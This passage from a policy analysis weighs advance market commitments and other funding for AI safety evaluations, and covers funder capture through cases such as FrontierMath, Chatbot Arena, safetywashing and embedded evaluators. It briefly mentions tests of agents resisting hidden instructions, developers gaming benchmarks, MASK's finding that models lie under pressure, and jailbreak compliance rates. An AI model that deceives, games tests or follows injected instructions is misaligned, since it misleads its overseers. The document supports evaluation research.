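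The AMC looks worthwhile even if the comparison is badly wrong. If we count the whole $1.5 billion, plus $3.50 for each of the roughly 200 million extra doses, the AMC cost less than $200 per year of healthy life saved. If it caused only a tenth of the difference, the cost would be about $1,300. That is still below the World Health Organization's standard for a highly cost-effective programme, one year's income per person, which was $1,638 in these countries when the AMC began.

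A programme can pass that test and still overpay. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objects that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK and that the donors lacked the cost data to negotiate a lower price. Supply also fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries.

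Kremer and colleagues reply that losing the vaccine would have been far worse than overpaying for it. They calculate that cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 would have been a mistake if it carried more than a 1.5% risk of the companies refusing, assuming the savings went to health programmes that just met the WHO standard. If the savings could instead fund a programme that saved a year of healthy life for $150, the acceptable risk rises to 25%.

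The pilot supports paying suppliers to expand and maintain a known kind of AI safety test more than it supports paying them to invent a new one. The case for using an AMC to fund a new way of detecting deceptive models, for example, would be mostly theoretical.

### Frontier's carbon removal

Frontier is an advance market commitment for technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Five companies, including Stripe and Google's parent Alphabet, started it in 2022. It mostly arranges contracts to buy tons of carbon removal "if and when they are delivered", according to Frontier's *Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta, and McKinsey launch advance market commitment*. Suppliers can show these contracts to lenders. Frontier also makes small advance purchases from companies still testing their technology.

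In June 2026 buyers added $915 million, bringing the total commitment to $1.8 billion. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) names six buyers, including the AI developer Anthropic. By October, buyers had contracted to pay $679 million for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal, but suppliers had delivered only 91,837 tons, or 5%, according to Frontier's *Progress*. At the average contract price of $370 a ton, the delivered tons would be worth about $34 million, less than 2% of the total commitment.

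Frontier's suppliers are still building plants, so slow delivery does not mean that Frontier has failed, but it does mean that the promises are mostly untested. CNA's *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026) reports that the new money will support 10 to 15 projects, with contracts of eight to ten years that run as late as 2040.

Frontier is also a looser AMC than the one Kremer and Glennerster proposed. It chooses its suppliers, and Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* explains that it doesn't know in advance how many tons it will buy or at what price. A company without a Frontier contract therefore has no definite promise to rely on. It can't count on the wider market either, since Microsoft makes about three-quarters of engineered carbon removal purchases and told some suppliers in 2026 that it would pause buying, according to CNA.

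### An open dataset sells no units

A vaccine maker gets paid for each dose, but the maker of an open dataset sells nothing, since one free copy can supply everyone. Downloads would be a poor substitute for sales because they are easy to fake and don't test demand as even a 20-cent payment does.

Frontier shows that a public good can still be sold in units. Everyone benefits from a ton of carbon removal, whoever pays for it. Suppliers can sell carbon removal by the ton because buyers agreed on how to count it. According to its *AB 1305 Disclosure*, Frontier's contracts require a third party to verify each supplier's tons. A funder of safety data would similarly have to choose a unit and pay someone to count it.

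The simplest unit of payment is an accepted item, such as one preference comparison in a neglected language or one distinct attack on an AI agent. Suppose the funder pays $20 an item, an honest item costs $12 to make, and a reworded copy costs $1. The supplier then makes $8 on an honest item and $19 on a copy. If auditors check one item in ten and refuse to pay for any copies they find, a copy still makes $17 on average. The funder would need to fine the supplier more than $90 for each copy caught to make honest work more profitable. The funder should also lower the price as the collection grows, because the thousandth example of an attack is worth less than the first. Payment per item suits large collections, but it gives the supplier no reason to maintain them or to care whether anyone uses them.

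A funder that mainly wants upkeep could instead pay, for example, $100,000 for every three months a test suite stays valid. The supplier would then bear the risk of rapid AI progress. A suite that cost $800,000 to build would take two years to break even, not counting upkeep, and many benchmarks saturate sooner than that.

If the suite counts as "valid" only while it can distinguish between the leading models, payment stops when they all become safe, even though that is the goal. A better rule would require that the suite still catch models that auditors have deliberately made unsafe.

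The closest equivalent to a vaccine dose is an independent evaluation run, meaning a test of a particular model requested by someone outside the supplier. A request shows that somebody wants the result. Runs work as a unit only while the test items are private, because anyone can run a public test without telling its maker. The suite is therefore a club good until the supplier publishes the items, which makes it a public good. If the supplier has to publish the score from each run, the results are public from the start.

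### An invented example: 20 runs of a held-out suite

Suppose a foundation promises $250,000 for each of the first 20 qualifying runs of a suite that tests whether AI agents resist hidden instructions, for a total of $5 million. The supplier keeps the test items private while the suite is in use and publishes them under an open licence when it retires the suite. Building the suite takes a year and costs $1.5 million. Each run costs another $50,000, mostly for new items, so the supplier keeps $200,000 per run.

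Without the promise, the supplier would face the vaccine maker's problem. Once the suite existed, users could push the price of a run down towards $50,000. At $60,000, each run would contribute $10,000 towards the $1.5 million, so 20 runs would contribute only $200,000.

With the promise, a supplier that ignores delay should build the suite if

p · n · $200,000 ≥ $1.5 million

where p is the chance that the suite will qualify and n is the number of runs it expects if so. Delay makes the offer less attractive. Suppose the runs take place at a rate of five a year after the suite is built, with payment at the end of each year. At a 15% cost of capital, the $4 million that the supplier keeps from all 20 runs is worth $2.48 million when it starts work.

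| Chance of qualifying | Runs needed to break even, ignoring delay | Expected value today of all 20 runs | Gain or loss after building costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | $2.48 million | $980,000 gain |
| 75% | 10 | $1.86 million | $360,000 gain |
| 50% | 15 | $1.24 million | $260,000 loss |
| 25% | 30, more than the offer covers | $620,000 | $880,000 loss |

The supplier therefore needs about a 60% chance of qualifying. A $500,000 grant for building would lower the required chance to about 40%. Kremer and colleagues also see AMCs as a supplement to grants, and the Serum Institute's vaccine received substantial grant funding.

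If the foundation instead paid for everything with grants, it would spend $1.5 million on each attempt and $1 million on running each suite that worked. If the grant panel chose teams with a 60% chance of success, each working suite would cost $3.5 million on average, compared with $5 million under the AMC. The AMC is cheaper only if the panel's choices would succeed less than 37.5% of the time.

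The $5 million fund is also too small to support two suppliers. If the foundation reserved ten runs for each, even a supplier certain to qualify could expect only $1.24 million in today's money, less than the cost of building. The foundation therefore can't encourage competition by holding money back for later entrants, as the pneumococcal AMC did.

Most of the specification has to deal with ways of collecting the money without providing a useful test:

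| Contract term | Abuse or failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Each run must test a new model, with at most four runs per developer | The supplier tests 20 nearly identical versions of one model |
| An approved outside user requests the run and pays $10,000, which the supplier may not refund | The supplier arranges runs that nobody wants and returns the fee out of its $200,000 |
| Auditors find errors in no more than 2% of items | Faulty items make the test look hard or a safe model look dangerous |
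| The suite catches models that auditors have made unsafe and passes models they know to be safe | Scores have little to do with safety |
| The supplier replaces a fifth of the items before each run | A developer keeps the prompts that reach its servers during a test and trains on them |
| The offer covers five runs a year, and unused runs lapse | A lone supplier takes its time |
| The foundation holds back the last two payments until the items are online | The supplier never retires the suite |

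The contract should also cap the price of any run after the twentieth, perhaps at $60,000, and let the supplier withhold items that would still be dangerous to publish. An independent panel would judge all of this against passing scores set before work starts.

Replacing the items could make the commitment unprofitable for the supplier. If the suite has 500 items, each run needs 100 new ones. At $400 each, the $40,000 cost fits within the $50,000 budget. At $1,000 each, a run costs $110,000, so the supplier keeps only $140,000 and needs an 86% chance of qualifying to break even. A funder that wants strong protection against contamination has to pay more per run.

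### Proposals for AI safety

Hardware suits an AMC because a buyer can count the devices and test whether they work. Delaney suggests an AMC for a set number of devices that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for converting data centres in this way. There may also be some commercial demand for related technology. IFP's *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification* argues that developers, data centres and their customers all want better ways to prove what is running on a chip.

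A commenter on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was part of a group considering an AMC for "AI safety credits". The comment does not define a credit. By analogy with carbon credits, each one would presumably represent a measured amount of safety work, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

Nobody appears to have launched an AMC for AI safety data or evaluations as of early December 2026, though a small or private one could have gone unnoticed. The nearest precedent may be from 2024, when Anthropic offered letters of intent to buy evaluations. Anthropic has since joined a much firmer commitment to buy carbon removal through Frontier.

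One obstacle is that each AMC needs its own contracts, judges and place to keep the money. In a 2026 article for the Center for Global Development, the director of the University of Chicago's Market Shaping Accelerator, which designs AMCs and prizes, proposes a permanent "AMC bank". The bank would write standard contracts, hold donors' money, arrange independent checks and pay suppliers. The World Bank did some of this for the pneumococcal AMC, but many schemes are too small to justify their own trust fund or fall outside a development bank's mission.

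The Accelerator has designed $10 billion to $12 billion worth of AMCs and prizes, ranging from $12 million for water-safety sensors to several billion for COVID-19 vaccines. Its published list includes nothing for AI safety. A standing institution could matter more for safety tests than for vaccines, because fixed costs are a larger share of the total in small schemes. If the legal work and judging cost $500,000, they would add 10% to the cost of the hypothetical $5 million AMC but only 0.03% to that of the pneumococcal AMC.

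## How funders influence what is measured and published

Whoever writes an AMC's specification decides what the test will measure, and funders have similar influence under every other funding method. Some of this influence is useful, since a funder may know which hazards matter most. The influence becomes capture when a funder or a tested company uses it for its own benefit.

### Four routes of capture

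A funder can bias a test without falsifying a single score:

| Route | How it could favour the funder | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | The funder pays for tests that make its models look good | Hazards that outside experts consider serious get no money, or the funder drops a topic after a bad result |
| Early access to items | The funder tunes its models on items that rivals cannot see | Its models do much better on those items than on similar held-out ones |
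| Control over publication | The funder delays or removes unwelcome findings | Planned studies never appear, or bad results come out later than good ones |
| Dependence on future money | The evaluator softens its findings to win the next contract | Evaluators treat paying companies more leniently than others on the same evidence |

Showing that a funder could have interfered is much easier than showing that it did. For example, a contract may allow a company to delete findings even if the company never does so. An evaluator may also guess what a funder wants and provide it without being asked, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the funder had no influence.

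### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematical ability rather than safety, is a well-documented case of a developer paying for a benchmark and then announcing a record score on it. Epoch AI presented the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its main funder. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the work, as Fortune (2025) reported after a contractor complained publicly.

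The complaint in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* concerned the people who wrote the benchmark's problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians contributed without knowing of OpenAI's role, and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Some might have refused or asked for more money had they known.

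Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the problems. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later said that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the project, but needed OpenAI's permission to name the company. It had asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

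OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch can test any developer's model on them and publish the results, but it cannot show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so a rival cannot get the same access just by paying. Epoch said in its defence that a benchmark of this size is expensive and that it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems.

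OpenAI gets the questions but not the solutions for 50 of the 300 problems. Epoch had cited this held-out set as a safeguard, but *bruce's Shortform* pointed out that it did not exist yet. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set.

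The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had demonstrated, and Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power and an earlier set of problems.

Comparing scores on the 250 open problems and the 50 held-out ones would be better evidence, but it could detect only a large advantage. If a model's true score is 25% on both sets, the measured gap between them has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. OpenAI's access would have to raise its score by 13 points or more to produce a clear gap. Splitting the problems evenly would lower that threshold only to about 10 points, so an operator should look for the same gap across several models. OpenAI also has the 50 held-out questions and could hire mathematicians to solve them.

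Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. This addresses the secrecy but does not change OpenAI's ownership or access. OpenAI had early access and some control over what Epoch could disclose, but this does not prove that it misused the access or influenced any score Epoch published.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by having visitors vote between pairs of unnamed models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as an academic project. They formed a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month. The company began selling evaluations to developers that September, and by January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. The company now depends on revenue from businesses whose models it ranks, though its founders promised to keep the leaderboard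 neutral.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) appeared as the project was becoming a company. It drew on about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Its main finding was that a few large developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score they chose. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

If all 27 versions were equally good and chance gave each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring version would, on average, score about 20 points above its true quality. The operator can remove this advantage by scoring the chosen version again with new votes. Private testing also lets a developer learn what the site's voters like and train its model to provide it, an advantage that new votes do not remove.

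Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test how much such data helped, they trained a model on different mixtures. The model won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, compared with 23.5% when the mixture contained none.

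The operators replied that any developer could test models privately, that they had published this policy in 2024, and that the leaderboard showed only publicly available models. They objected that the training experiment was scored by an AI judge instead of human voters. They also disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models on the site, because it left out open-weight models such as Llama. The share was 40.9% with those included.

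These replies cast doubt on some of the paper's numbers more than on its main criticism. A university team that can afford to train only one version of a model gains little from a right to test 27. But many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

Llama 4 showed that tuning a model to the Arena's voters can raise its rank. Meta publicised the second-place score of an experimental version that it had optimised for conversation, but the version it released to the public later ranked 32nd. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules. Private testing let Meta tune its model to the voters without funding the Arena. The operators had allowed this testing partly because unreleased models attract visitors.

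### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

A funder's choice of topic may be the hardest kind of influence to detect, because a well-run test can still measure something that makes its sponsor look good. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever controls benchmarks gains power over how the public sees AI progress. If a "safety" score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can present ordinary product improvements as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing" in a paper of that name.

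They first gave dozens of models ordinary capability tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single weighted average of the test scores that best captured the differences between models. This average accounted for about three-quarters of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means reversed rankings.

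| What the benchmark tests | Approximate correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Moral judgement (ETHICS) | 0.8 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.8 |
| Confidence in answers, by Brier score | More than 0.9 |
| Confidence in answers, by calibration error | 0.2 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | −0.9 |

Calibration error measures whether answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The Brier score also rewards being right more often, so it mostly tracks capability. A sponsor could turn a flat trend into an improving one by switching from calibration error to the Brier score, without changing the questions.

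A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that gives correct medical information is safer than one that doesn't, even if it does so because it knows more. But such a test needs less charitable money, because developers already have commercial reasons to improve what it measures. The correlation also describes a group of models at one time, so a new training method could still raise safety at a given level of capability.

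Developers can report how much a model's safety score improved beyond what is usual for its gain in capability. Suppose that, across many models, a 10-point gain in capability usually comes with an 8-point gain on a safety test. If a new model gains 10 points in capability and 9 in safety, only one of the safety points is above the trend. A funder could require grantees to publish this adjusted gain alongside the raw score.

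Some of the same researchers then built a test to avoid the problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. The model fails only if it contradicts its belief, so it gets no credit for knowing more. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The Center for AI Safety helped produce both papers and several of the benchmarks in the first one, so it also had an interest in this topic, although some of its benchmarks did badly.

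None of this proves that developers choose flattering topics on purpose. Testing that would require comparing the correlations of developer-funded benchmarks with those of benchmarks funded by others.

### Terms for outside evaluators in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These agreements cover assessments of particular companies, not open benchmarks, but they show what outside scrutiny developers will accept. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

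| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None from Anthropic, which supplies free use of its models, equipment and workspace | None from OpenAI, which supplies computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
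| Publication | METR publishes and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Openness about limits | METR can say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | Transluce can say whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list the access it asked for |

Information about METR's terms with Anthropic comes partly from press reports. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) covers payment, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) covers equipment and redactions, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) covers the lack of a veto. Transluce published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and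 can ask them to delay publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a power to redact can matter. According to the report, METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason and one that a safety-minded evaluator might share. But without the evidence, readers cannot check the conclusions and have to trust METR's judgement.

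METR also published a conclusion that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier METR exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also allowed redactions, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, nothing the companies removed was important to its conclusions. Similar powers to redact therefore had very different effects, and outsiders could learn this only because METR had the right to describe those effects.

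Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and notes that financial auditors must avoid many such relationships. METR's donation funding and published conflict-of-interest policy remove most of its financial dependence on AI companies, but an evaluator that needs a company's cooperation still has a reason not to antagonise it.

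The main complaint about OpenAI is that it gave assessors less access than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

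Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge but welcomes it because OpenAI started it voluntarily. Two of the programme's terms are useful models for other funders. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to its four-month project. Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will see findings that the public cannot.

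Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to businesses. The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers not to use embedded evaluators that have other significant business with them. Accenture may do good work, but if its relationship with Anthropic deteriorates, it could lose business from the partnership as well as an evaluation fee.

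### Evidence from auditors, credit ratings and drug trials

Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year in profit from a developer that renews its contract with 90% probability after each favourable report. Each renewal is then worth an expected $2 million in future profit. If a critical report lowers the chance of renewal to 50%, publishing it costs the evaluator an expected $800,000, which gives the evaluator a financial incentive not to publish it even if the developer makes no threats.

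The standard example is Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie describe. One scandal can't show how common the problem is, but a trial with Indian pollution auditors provides much stronger evidence.

Factories in the state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a system in which the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool and remeasured the pollution at some sites. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

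Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the rules, and the factories responded by polluting less. Some auditors worked under both systems and were honest only under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show whether random assignment would work without the fixed fee and the checks.

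Credit ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, then raised its ratings to match once companies paid. The increase was concentrated among bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit.

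Adding evaluators may not help if the company being evaluated chooses among them. Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that when Fitch, a third credit rating agency, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Several AI evaluators could check one another's work, but they could also compete for business by being less demanding.

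Control over publication can distort a field even when every study is sound. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 company-sponsored trials registered with the US drug regulator to the results published in medical journals. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator judged positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished trials only because the regulator had a full list, and no such list exists for AI evaluations.

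Pollution auditors measure something physical against a legal limit, and rating agencies eventually learn which bonds default. AI evaluators have less to check their results against, so bias could be easier to introduce and harder to find. However, anyone can rerun an open benchmark, whereas pollution auditors can't remeasure past emissions.

### Governments and foundations

Public funding avoids dependence on developers but leaves evaluators dependent on politics. In Britain, for example, the government chose the topic when its institute stopped focusing on bias. In the United States, the government's *AI Action Plan* (2025) asked CAISI to test Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) included such a test but none for agreement with American government positions.

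According to the same evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models. Other researchers can check this result by testing DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, so a government's interest in the outcome is a reason to repeat the test rather than dismiss it.

Foundations may have financial interests too. Jaan Tallinn, one of the AI Safety Fund's backers, led Anthropic's first major investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose wealth funds Good Ventures, was also an early investor in the company. Many people in AI safety know these donors and hope for their support, so a researcher might avoid criticising a developer that the donors admire, even if the donors would not mind. There is no good evidence of how often this happens. Researchers could look for it by comparing how evaluators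 with and without such donors rate the same models.

### Which safeguards work against which route

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt and would have prevented much of the anger over FrontierMath. It should cover who paid, who owns the items, who has seen them and who can delay or edit the results. Transluce plans to report its working conditions in a standard format from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would make agreements easier to compare.

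Disclosure alone can backfire, however. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Similarly, a reader who learns that OpenAI owns a benchmark has no way to know how many points to subtract from a score.

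Pooled funding prevents dependence on any one developer, but the contributors can still jointly avoid awkward topics or later take control of the pool, as the Frontier Model Forum did with the AI Safety Fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose also giving assessors a protected way to report interference and penalizing companies that retaliate.

Random assignment has the best evidence behind it when combined with fixed fees and independent checks. Repeating one evaluation in five as a check would add about 20% to the cost if a repeat costs as much as the original. Random assignment works less well when few people have the necessary skills. If only two teams can test for biological weapons risks, each will examine the same developers repeatedly. A benchmark funder could still randomly assign auditors to look for faulty items, since many more people can do that work.

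A funder can protect publication by agreeing on a deadline for redactions, after which the evaluator is free to publish. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance warning of security flaws that criminals could exploit and that have a specific fix, but it leaves more freedom to publish on problems with a model's behaviour. Evaluators could also register each test publicly before starting it, so that outsiders would notice if the results never appeared. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed reports at least every three months, which would make a long silence easy to notice.

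To prevent developers from seeing held-out test items early, a third party should hold both the questions and the answers, unlike in the FrontierMath agreement, and run the tests on computers where the developer cannot record the prompts. The third party also needs funding, which should not come mainly from the developer with the most to gain from seeing the items.

These measures do little to change which topics are tested, because an honest evaluator can run a secure, well-disclosed test of the wrong thing. A pool could publish the proposals it rejects and reserve part of its money, perhaps a quarter, for testing hazards chosen by people outside AI companies. That money could fund tests that the contributors might never have chosen.
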